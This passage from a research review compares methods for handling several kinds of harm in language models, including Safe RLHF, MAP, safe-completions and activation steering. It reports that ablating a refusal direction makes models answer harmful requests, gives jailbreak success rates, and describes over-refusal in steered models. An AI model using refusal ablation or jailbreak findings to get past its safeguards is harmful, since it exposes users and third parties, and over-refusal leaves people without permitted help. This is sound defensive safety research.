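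The transfer has at least two possible explanations. The model might acquire a general character from the examples, or it might just learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious. Del Pinal and colleagues favor the first. They asked the models whether they would endorse each of 360 moral statements. The consequentialist model trained only on harassment sided with utilitarianism on 84% of the relevant statements and with deontology on 32%. The figures were 35% and 96% for the corresponding deontological model, and 61% and 63% for the helpful-only model.

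The models had therefore learned a way of reasoning about ethics from refusals of harassment, but this doesn't show that the reasoning causes the refusals in other categories. The models may instead refuse anything suspicious, which would earn a very good score on HarmBench because it contains only harmful requests. The 500 helpful training examples should discourage blanket refusal, but a test of over-refusal would better distinguish the two explanations.

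The transfer doesn't extend to copyright. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, but Del Pinal and colleagues left these out because even their broadly trained models did badly on them, as did larger models with full safety training. Including them would make the averages in the table worse. The researchers suspect that their training data had too few good examples of such requests. Another possible reason is that a request for song lyrics doesn't look harmful. To refuse it, a model has to recognize the song as protected, which it doesn't learn from being trained to refuse insults.

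The best constitution depended on the harm. The virtue-ethical examples gave the lowest harmful rate for cybercrime under broad training (6%), and the deontological ones gave the lowest for misinformation (3%). A developer could therefore train one model on a mixture of examples, using the best constitution for each category of harm. Del Pinal and colleagues think this model might do very well on the listed harms, but worry that it would be an "ethical Frankenstein" whose behavior on unlisted harms would be hard to predict. They leave testing this to future work.

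### One cost for 14 kinds of harm

All the examples in that experiment were answers to imitate, so nobody had to decide how much worse one harm is than another. The question comes up in reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every answer. In ordinary RLHF, a single reward covers helpfulness and every harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harm.

Their raters compared each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the request "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is more harmless. The raters also labeled each answer as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Separate questions were apparently easier to answer, since raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7%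 when they gave a single overall preference.

From these data the researchers trained two models. A reward model R scores helpfulness in the usual way. A cost model C scores harm, and its training minimizes

−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l)),

where y_w is the more harmful answer of the pair, y_l is the less harmful one, and s is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe answers below it, so the sign of the cost separates safe from harmful.

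The language model then learns to

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, E is the average, and the setting d makes the limit stricter or looser. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every single answer, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average.

To solve this problem, they used a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on the cost that changes during training:

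min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, J_R for the average reward and J_C for the average cost plus d. Training alternates between changing the model to raise the reward minus λ times the cost and adjusting λ, which goes up if the average cost is above the limit and down if it is below. Harm therefore counts for more in the next round of training when the model is too harmful, and helpfulness regains priority once the model is within the limit.

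The alternative is scalarization, which combines the helpfulness and harmlessness objectives using a weight fixed in advance. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Training with the extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 produced smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The researchers put Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, through three rounds of this training. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that people labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model considerably more helpful than Alpaca.

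### What a shared cost can hide

Safe RLHF separates harm from helpfulness, but it combines the 14 categories of harm in the raters' instructions into a single label, ranking and cost.

Suppose that 80% of the training prompts might lead to hateful answers and 20% might lead to leaks of personal data. The model handles the first group well, with a cost of −1 for each answer, and leaks data in the second, with a cost of +2 each. The average cost is

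0.8 · (−1) + 0.2 · 2 = −0.4.

With d = 0 the model is within the limit, so λ falls and training concentrates on helpfulness, even though every answer about personal data is harmful. A separate limit for privacy would catch this if the developer averaged the privacy cost over only the privacy prompts. If the average also included the hate prompts, where there is no personal data to leak, their low privacy costs could again bring the average within the limit.

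Pooled results can hide a bad category in the same way. If each of the 14 categories had the same number of evaluation prompts, a harmful rate of 2.45% could mean 2.45% in every category, or 34% in one and zero in the other 13. The main results of Dai and colleagues give only the pooled figure. (Other researchers have since measured a Safe RLHF model on several separate risks, which a later section covers.)

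A shared cost also sets the rate at which training trades one harm against another. Both answers in each comparison respond to the same prompt, so raters seldom have to weigh an insult against a leaked address. But training adds up costs across all prompts, so a large enough improvement on hate can offset a somewhat worse answer on privacy. Nobody chose this rate, which depends on how far above or below zero the cost model scores each kind of answer.

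Dai and colleagues describe constrained reinforcement learning in its general form, which allows any number of cost functions, each with its own threshold. With several costs, the penalty would be λ₁J₁ + λ₂J₂ + … + λₙJₙ, and each weight would rise only while its own harm exceeded its limit. They used one cost, and they list extending the framework to more categories of preference as future work.

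Using a single cost model avoids having to find enough labeled examples to train each of fourteen models, which would be difficult for rare harms. If knowledge about harassment helps a model recognize other harms, as the experiments with constitutions suggest, a cost model trained on pooled data may also judge a rare harm better than a separate model trained on only a few examples of it.

Later methods mainly change how the limit is enforced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. Both papers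 describe Safe RLHF as using a single cost for harmfulness. A stronger guarantee about that cost would still permit the privacy failure in the example, because the average cost there is below the limit.

### A target for each value

The Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette (MAP) gives every value its own target. Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, have the developer list a desired average level c for each value, which they call a value palette, and then solve

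minimize E[KL(p ‖ p₀)] subject to E[rᵢ(x, y)] ≥ cᵢ for every value i.

Here p₀ is the original model, p is the new one, and rᵢ is a reward that scores answers on value i. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the original model's. MAP therefore aims to make the smallest change to the model that meets every target.

The solution multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its rewards:

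p(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(λ₁r₁(x, y) + … + λₘrₘ(x, y)).

A developer could use this to correct a distributional harm. Suppose that a chatbot writes stories about doctors and that 20% of the doctors are women. Let r be 1 for a story with a female doctor and 0 for any other story, and set the target at 0.5. With λ = log 4, or about 1.39, each story with a female doctor becomes four times as likely relative to the others, and the new share is

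4 · 0.2 / (4 · 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

Maximizing this reward would push the share toward 100%, but MAP stops at the target. An average is the right way to express a balance, though it is a poor way to limit leaks of personal data because it can hide a few bad cases. This example is only an illustration, and Wang and colleagues work with more general values such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor.

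To find the weights, MAP maximizes

g(λ) = −log E₀[exp(λ₁r₁ + … + λₘrₘ)] + λ₁c₁ + … + λₘcₘ, with every λ ≥ 0,

where E₀ is the average over answers from the original model. In practice the program samples about 2,000 answers, scores each one on every value, and adjusts the weights step by step. It raises λᵢ while the reweighted average of reward i is below its target and lowers it when the average is above. This takes little computation because the program can reuse the same answers throughout.

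If the weights never settle, the targets cannot all be met together. Suppose half of a model's answers score 1 on avoiding hate and 0 on privacy, and the other half score the reverse. Either value could reach 0.8 alone, but the two scores always add up to 1, so they cannot both reach 0.8. MAP can then suggest lower targets.

Once the weights are known, the developer can generate several candidate answers to each prompt and pick one with probability proportional to exp(Σ λᵢrᵢ). This leaves the model unchanged but requires more computation for every answer. Alternatively, the developer can train the model by reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards.

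### How the targets affect each other

Wang and colleagues also derive the rate at which the weights change with the targets, dλ/dc = V⁻¹, where V is the covariance matrix of the rewards under the new model. Researchers can use this to calculate how strongly two harms interact.

Take a reward for avoiding hate and a reward for protecting privacy, each with a variance of 1, and raise the hate target by 0.1. The effect on the weights depends on the correlation between the two rewards:

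| Correlation | Change in hate weight | Change in privacy weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| 0.9 | +0.53 | −0.47 |

If the two rewards were uncorrelated, the developer could treat the harms independently. With a negative correlation, less hateful answers tend to be worse on privacy, so the privacy weight has to rise to keep privacy at its old level. With a strong positive correlation, progress on hate also improves privacy, and the privacy weight can fall, but a small change in the target then changes the weights a great deal. If the two rewards were nearly identical, the program could hardly determine which needed more weight.

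MAP ends by maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front, even though no weighted sum could select option C in the earlier example. This is consistent because their proof allows any probability distribution over answers, including the mixture of A and B that beats C. A real network cannot represent every distribution, as they acknowledge, so a model trained this way may not reach its targets exactly.

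Some weights improve every value at once, but they may be hard to guess. Wang and colleagues tried random weights on a small model, OPT-1.3B, and found that the range of successful weights shrank when they added humor to helpfulness and harmlessness. This is a reason to calculate the weights from targets, especially if a developer wants to limit a dozen harms.

A developer could also train a model on one value after another. Training on the second value can undo some progress on the first, so a single pass may miss the targets. Wang and colleagues show that cycling through the values leads to the same result as solving for all of them together. If that holds in practice, a developer could train separately for each harm, but would have to return to the earlier harms after treating the later ones.

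A third approach, rewarded soups, trains a separate copy of the model for each reward and then averages the copies' weights. Wang and colleagues describe it as an approximation that takes little compute, because a developer can try different mixtures without further training. SafetyDPO merges its experts in a similar way.

MAP can still treat several harms as a single value. In one demonstration, Wang and colleagues set targets for Llama2-7B-chat's humor, helpfulness and harmlessness at the 80th percentile of the original model's scores. Harmlessness was again one value with one reward. A developer could replace it with separate rewards for hate, privacy and sexual content and use the same equations, but each reward would need its own training data.

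### Four kinds of harmlessness in one prompt

*PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides harmlessness into four values: non-toxicity, fairness, information safety and responsible uses. But it changes only the instructions that the model receives. Its program samples answers, has another language model score them on each value, and searches for an instruction that makes the best answers more likely. It then repeats these steps with the new instruction.

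The main part of the objective is a sum of logarithms, Σ log q(v_k | x, y), where q estimates how well answer y reflects value v_k. This sum penalizes an answer that neglects one value, because it ranks answers by the product of their scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same plain sum as 0.5 and 0.5, but their product is 0.09 rather than 0.25. Another part of the objective penalizes answers that merely copy wording from the examples.

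The method produced modest gains. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's average for the four harmless values rose from 3.89 without instructions to 4.17 with the method. A plain instruction to follow the values reached 4.03, and the best competing method reached 4.18. Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of helpful and harmless values from two to eight, and overall scores tended to fall as the number grew. GPT-4o judged the fairness of each answer separately, so the scores would miss harms that appear only across many answers.

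### OpenAI's safe-completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models learned to comply with or refuse a request based mostly on what the user seemed to intend. This works badly for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge at a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

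Safe-completion training evaluates the answer instead. Every training prompt belongs to a category, such as erotic content or privacy, and each category has its own written policy. In the first stage, developers give a model the prompt and the policy, and the model either answers fully, gives only general and safe information, or refuses and suggests an alternative. The developers then train a new model on the prompt and response without the policy, so that it learns to apply the rules without being shown them.

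In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each answer gets the reward

r = h · s,

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. An answer can also score well on h by helping indirectly, for example with a clear explanation of the refusal and a safer alternative.

| Answer to a dangerous request | h | s | h + s | h · s |
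|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| General information and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Useful answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.63 |

Adding these invented scores would rate full instructions almost as high as a bare refusal, while multiplying them gives full instructions a zero. As the last row shows, an answer with a minor violation can still score higher than a fully compliant one under the product if it is sufficiently more helpful, even though Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. Safe RLHF isn't strict for individual answers either, because it limits their average cost.

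The methods differ in where they keep the harms separate:

| Method | Data | Objective | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional training, Del Pinal and colleagues | One category or a mixture | Imitation of safe answers, the same for all harms | One model |
| Safe RLHF | 14 categories, reduced to one label | One cost for all harms | One model |
| MAP | Separate reward for each value | Separate targets, turned into one weighted sum | One model, or the original with a choice among candidates |
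| Rewarded soups | Separate reward for each value | Separate training runs | One model with averaged weights |
| PICACO | Separate description of each harm | Sum of separate scores | Original model with one added instruction |
| Safe-completions | Category and policy for each prompt | One formula, with a different policy for each category | One model |

Safe-completion training uses the same algorithm to train one model on every harm together. The safety score is only partly shared across harms, because the rules behind it change with the category. OpenAI therefore does not need a single definition of harm and can revise one policy without rewriting the others. However, a request that involves two harms, such as a hateful message containing someone's address, would presumably have to fit into one category, and that category's policy might not cover the other harm.

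### Results by harm category

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained one model on refusals and another on safe-completions, keeping everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers per prompt. A reasoning model judged whether each answer was safe under the policy for its category.

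In the controlled pair, safe-completion training kept safety the same or improved it in most categories:

- *Illicit behavior* (67% of prompts): safety improved clearly on dual-use requests but fell slightly on openly malicious ones.
- *Hate* (14%): safety improved clearly on malicious requests.
- *Sensitive information* (10%): safety stayed about the same or improved, and answers to malicious requests became much more helpful.
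- *Erotic content* (9%): safety stayed about the same or improved.

GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 in all four categories. Overall, it was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Helpfulness, which the researchers scored only for safe answers, also rose in every category. On malicious requests overall, it rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model explained its refusals and offered alternatives.

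An average over categories could easily hide the slight loss on malicious illicit requests. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures are probably less serious, because unsafe answers from the safe-completion model were generally less harmful than those from the refusal model. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the two models were about equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

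More than two-thirds of the test prompts concern illicit behavior, so the overall averages mostly reflect that category. The human evaluation covered only illicit behavior, with reviewers comparing answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policies. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. The evidence for hate, erotic content and sensitive information comes only from the automatic judge.

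The categories are also broad. "Sensitive information" includes leaks of personal data, political influence campaigns and defamation, so the category's score could stay stable while performance on one of them changed. OpenAI trained both models in the controlled pair on all the categories together. The comparison tests two ways of handling risky requests, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have done better on privacy or hate with a separate objective for each.

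## Whether harms share a direction inside language models

How much separate treatment a harm needs may depend on how a language model represents it. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in a model's activations. If hate, fraud and privacy violations all shifted the activations the same way, a developer could cover them all by monitoring or changing that one direction, and perhaps cover harms nobody had listed. Such a shared signal would be the strongest sense of "one method". It could also help explain why training on harassment alone made a model refuse many other harmful requests. If each harm instead had its own direction, developers might face conflicts between categories like those in image guidance.

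Researchers often find a direction by running harmful and harmless prompts through the model and subtracting the average activation for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones. They can use the resulting vector v to change the model's behavior. Steering adds a multiple of v to an activation h, giving h + αv. Ablation removes the component of h along v, giving h − (h · v̂)v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1.

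### Refusal and harmfulness

Early evidence pointed to a single direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ablated one direction in several chat models, which then answered harmful requests they would normally refuse. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

However, a model can refuse a request without representing it as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations a few tokens later, after the fixed markers that a chat program adds. At the end of the request, prompts grouped mainly by harmfulness, but after the markers they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

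Zhao and colleagues then extracted a direction at each position and asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The researchers also found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did.

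*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, and those for safety and content policy were closer to each other than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features common to all refusals, while other features mostly shape how the model phrases each kind.

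A developer can use one refusal direction against many harms, but strengthening it also makes the model refuse harmless requests. It would not correct stereotyping, because refusing requests does not make the model's answers more balanced.

### How much 55 kinds of harm have in common

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, looked for shared structure among 55 narrow kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hate. For each kind, they trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten harmless ones. A linear probe is a simple classifier whose weights form a direction.

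They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the main axes of a set of vectors and gives each axis a singular value σ for its importance. The effective rank is the smallest number of axes m for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95.

The effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If all 55 directions had the same length, an effective rank of 1 would mean they typically lay within about 13 degrees of a single axis.

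This axis may partly reflect differences in wording or style, because all the probes used the same small set of harmless prompts, which came from a different dataset than the harmful ones. It also may not capture everything about harm. When the researchers removed each harm's probe direction and trained a new probe on what remained, average accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87, so plenty of information that could identify harmful prompts was still there.

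### What remains after removing general harm

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied the part of each category's direction that the others do not share. They used closely matched prompts to reduce the effect of differences in style. For example, they paired a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in secret with a request for the same plan for tomatoes. They kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.

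The calculation has three steps, which they carried out separately for each layer:

1. Take 100 pairs from one category, such as fraud, and record the activation at the last token of each request. The average for the harmful prompts minus the average for the harmless ones is the category vector v_c.
2. Do the same with 100 pairs drawn about evenly from all the categories. This gives the general vector v_g.
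3. Subtract from the category vector the part that lies along the general vector. What remains is the category residual, r_c = v_c − (v_c · v̂_g)v̂_g.

In two dimensions, let the general vector be (1, 0) and the category vector (0.8, 0.6). The category vector extends 0.8 along the general one, so subtracting (0.8, 0) leaves a residual of (0, 0.6). The residual is always at a right angle to the general vector.

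A residual might still reflect only a category's subject matter, such as money or sex. To test this, Park and colleagues added residuals to the activations of harmless prompts and asked the models a version of Zhao's question about whether the request could cause harm. They tested 11 categories in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. The residuals for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and those for the remaining five categories, including fraud and malware, had weak or near-zero effects. The order of the categories was similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between pairs (1 would mean identical rankings). So some harms seem to have their own signal in addition to the general one, and these tend to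 be the same harms in different models.

The effect on refusals was less consistent, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen, the hate residual raised the share of harmless prompts judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases. The illegal-activity residual raised harm judgments by only 5.1 points but caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. These percentages fit a sample of 99 prompts, so the refusal counts would be one and seven. The difference in harm judgments is much more reliable, and a second set of prompts gave consistent results overall.

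These effect sizes do not show how much each residual matters in ordinary use. Park and colleagues scaled all residuals to the same length before adding them, so a category with a tiny natural residual was steered as strongly as one with a large residual. They also steered Qwen more strongly than the other models because the weaker setting barely changed its answers.

A residual can also add to the general harm signal. When the researchers added a residual at a single layer, activations in later layers usually moved toward the general vector, and farther than when they added random vectors at right angles to it. For example, suppose x measures the general component and the next layer turns (x, y) into (x + 0.5y, y). The residual (0, 0.6) becomes (0.3, 0.6), so its component along the general vector rises from 0 to 0.3. Ablating the general direction in one layer may therefore fail to remove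 the signal, because later layers can rebuild it from the residual.

### Whether the general direction covers every harm

One intervention would be enough only if changing the general direction alone worked for all 11 categories. Park and colleagues did not test this, since they added only residuals, and only to harmless prompts. A direct test would be to steer the model along the general direction while it responds to harmful requests, then count the harmful answers in each category. If the method worked much better on fraud than on hate, the hate residual might be one reason.

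Their selection of prompts also favors harms the models already recognize, because they dropped every pair whose harmful prompt the model answered. This rule would often exclude requests for copyrighted text, which even models with full safety training handle badly. A general direction is probably most likely to miss harms like these.

Shah and colleagues came closer to a direct test by steering Llama along the main axis of their 55 probes. At the best setting, the model gave safe answers to all 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and so to every category of harm those prompts covered. But it had already answered 89 of them safely without steering, so the method only had to change 11 answers.

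Steering worked less well against AutoDAN, a program that keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies. It reduced AutoDAN's success rate from 94% to 50% in Llama, but the rate stayed at 100% in Qwen2-7B. The researchers measured side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Llama's accuracy fell slightly at the strongest settings. But a multiple-choice test reveals little about whether a model refuses harmless requests, which is the most obvious risk of steering every prompt.

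It is also unclear what this steering changed. Shah and colleagues subtracted their harm direction and got safer answers. In Zhao's experiments, subtracting the harmfulness direction made models judge harmful requests to be harmless, which ought to make their answers less safe. The results may differ because singular value decomposition does not determine which end of an axis is positive, so Shah and colleagues may have pushed the activations toward "harmful" by subtracting. Developers using a harm direction need to know whether it represents recognizing harm or producing it, since these call for opposite interventions.

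### MAT-Steer: a vector and a gate for each attribute

Developers can also give each harm its own vector and try to stop the vectors from interfering with one another. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAT-Steer, a method for steering attributes that may conflict. In its example, a user asks how immigration has harmed the job market. A model steered only toward helpfulness may accept the premise, and one steered only away from bias may decline to answer.

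MAT-Steer learns a vector θ_t for each attribute t, along with a gate that controls how strongly the vector affects each token:

G_t(a) = σ(w_t · a + b_t).

Here a is the token's activation, w_t and b_t are learned numbers, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The new activation is

a + G₁(a)θ₁ + G₂(a)θ₂ + … + G_T(a)θ_T,

scaled back to its original length. In the immigration question, the bias gate should open at "harmed" and stay nearly closed at "the". If it were 0.9 at the first word and 0.05 at the second, the bias vector would affect "harmed" 18 times as strongly.

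The program learns the vectors and gates from examples of good and bad answers for each attribute. It minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

- *Alignment* measures how far the steered activations of bad answers are from those of good answers. It compares whole distributions, so the developer does not need a good and a bad answer to the same question.
- *Preservation* penalizes gates that open on good answers, using the sum of G_t(a)².
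- *Sparsity* penalizes the sum of the gates on bad answers, so that only the relevant vectors act on each token.
- *Orthogonality* penalizes the squared cosine between each pair of vectors, which pushes them toward right angles.

When two vectors are at right angles, adding one does not change the activation's component along the other. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold many such vectors. The penalty still allows some overlap, which can help when attributes are similar.

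Nguyen and colleagues trained one set of vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias together, and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about each. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Toxicity (Toxigen) | Bias (BBQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| DPO | 56.1% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| Separate LoRAs, merged | 53.3% | 54.7% | 55.4% |
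| LITO, another steering method | 58.6% | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

This is joint application because one steered model improved on all three attributes. The steered model also did better than one made by training a LoRA for each attribute and merging them, an approach similar to SafetyDPO's. But a model's choice between given answers is easier to control than the text it writes freely, and a multiple-choice test would miss distributional harms.

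The gates mostly worked as intended on a separate collection of toxic and neutral sentences. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on toxic sentences and 0.08 on neutral ones, while the gates for other attributes stayed at 0.14 or below. Steering made 86% of the toxic examples neutral.

Adding a science question-answering task to MAT-Steer's training lowered its average accuracy on the original three tests by only 0.32 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data lowered average accuracy by 2.74 points, but did slightly better on the new task (77.9% compared with 77.5%). The new task did not address another harm, so it may have conflicted less with the other attributes than, say, privacy would.

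Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA. Removing the preservation term lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, removing sparsity by 3.9, and removing orthogonality by 2.3. Choosing when to leave an activation alone thus seems more important than keeping the vectors at right angles. This comparison covers only truthfulness, though, and orthogonality might matter more for the balance between attributes.

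MAT-Steer applies its vectors in one layer (layer 14 for Llama-3.1-8B). Park's results suggest that vectors that are orthogonal in that layer can still affect the same direction in later layers, as category residuals and the general harm vector do.

*GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, chooses tokens more carefully when building steering vectors. It identifies the few tokens that most influence the model's preference between a good and a bad answer, then derives a vector from the effect of masking them. It builds a separate vector for each objective, such as truthfulness or low toxicity. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on the toxicity test by about 10 points and lowered MMLU performance by only 0.12%, compared with 17.78% for CAA, an older steering method. A selectively built vector can evidently do much less damage to a model's other abilities,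 but GrAInS has no mechanism like MAT-Steer's for combining several objectives.

### FineSteer: deciding when and how to steer

MAT-Steer's gates decide both when to intervene and which vectors to use. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, split this into two stages. The first stage decides whether a query needs steering at all. From examples that do, such as known jailbreak prompts, the program finds the main directions V in their activations and their average μ. For each new query with activation h, it then computes

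s = ‖Vᵀ(h − μ)‖² / ‖h − μ‖²,

the share of the activation's squared length that falls within those directions. For instance, if h − μ is (3, 4) and V is the horizontal axis, s = 9/25 = 0.36. Above a threshold the program steers at full strength, and below it the strength quickly drops toward zero. If the developer also has examples of ordinary queries, the program can learn the gate from both kinds.

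The second stage builds a vector for each query. During training, the program computes the difference in activations between a preferred and an undesired answer to each example query, then clusters similar differences. The center of each cluster is a "steering expert". For a new query, the program mixes the experts in proportions that depend on h, and a small network adds a correction.

Weng and colleagues tested FineSteer against seven kinds of jailbreak attack. On average, Llama-3.1-8B blocked 49% of the attacks without steering and 98% with it. Qwen2.5-7B went from 21% to 99%. FineSteer also raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 45% to 62% for Llama-3-8B, and from 48% to 54% for Qwen.

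They then removed each stage in turn from the Qwen version. The table shows truthful answers, success in blocking an attack called ReNeLLM, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Version | Truthful answers | Attacks blocked | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.4% | 4% | 97% |
| Gate, but the same vector for every query | 50.9% | 88% | 94% |
| Query-specific vectors, but no gate | 54.8% | 97% | 34% |
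| FineSteer | 54.3% | 97% | 95% |

Without the gate, the model blocks as many attacks but fails most of the math problems. With a single vector, it still blocks 88% of the attacks, but its truthfulness improves much less. This fits the finding that refusals largely share a direction. One vector works well when the desired response is always a refusal, but correcting false answers seems to require different changes for different questions.

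BiPO, a competing method, learns one vector and adds it to every query. In Llama, it blocked 99% of the attacks, slightly more than FineSteer. But on XSTest, a set of prompts that models tend to over-refuse, the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 92.8% to 8.4%. With FineSteer, the share was 90.6%.

Weng and colleagues evaluated FineSteer on safety and truthfulness as separate settings, so it is one method for both only in the "same algorithm" sense. Their main results divide the safety tests by type of attack, not by harms such as hate and privacy leakage. The main experiments also include no benchmark for toxicity or bias, and a vector that blocks a disguised request for malware may not help with a biased answer to an innocent question.

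### Whether steering changes only its target

A method that keeps its vectors apart can still affect behavior that nobody meant to change. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested this for steering that reduces over-refusal. They distinguished three kinds of specificity:

- *General specificity* means that unrelated abilities, such as fluency and math, stay the same.
- *Control specificity* means that closely related behavior stays the same. Here, the model should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
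- *Robust specificity* means that this related behavior also survives unusual conditions, such as jailbreaks.

One study compared five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One method, partial orthogonalization, is designed to protect proper refusals. It finds one direction for over-refusal and another for true refusal, makes the first orthogonal to the second, and then ablates the first. To make the comparison fair, the training data for the other methods also included examples of proper refusals.

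The table shows the results for partial orthogonalization, calculated from the starting values and changes that Goyal and Daumé report. Each cell gives the share before and after steering. For the jailbreak test, the researchers put each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, for a total of 2,500 combinations.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe answers to harmful requests | Safe answers with a jailbreak added |
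|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 93% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 91% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 96% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 72% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

The method made every model less safe when a jailbreak was added to harmful requests, though it appeared to have almost no side effects on ordinary harmful requests. The other four methods had the same problem, and safety fell by 5 to 30 percentage points across all 20 combinations of method and model. The models mostly kept their general abilities, except that one method badly damaged Qwen's. Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they steered models to rely more on information in the prompt. The models answered ordinary questions as well as before but were fooled more often by irrelevant or misleading passages.

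These experiments show that a test on ordinary prompts can miss a serious side effect, even when a method explicitly protects the affected behavior. MAT-Steer's main tests include no jailbreaks. However, the experiments do not include MAT-Steer or FineSteer, and they push models toward answering more requests, so they do not show that steering against toxicity or bias would weaken other safeguards.

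Goyal and Daumé think the problem arises because jailbreaks make harmful requests resemble harmless ones internally. In Qwen, jailbroken and harmless requests had similar activations at the last token of the prompt, so pushing the model to answer harmless requests also affected jailbroken ones. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that activations at the last token mainly reflect whether the model will refuse, so the two groups may be close only because the model was about to answer both.

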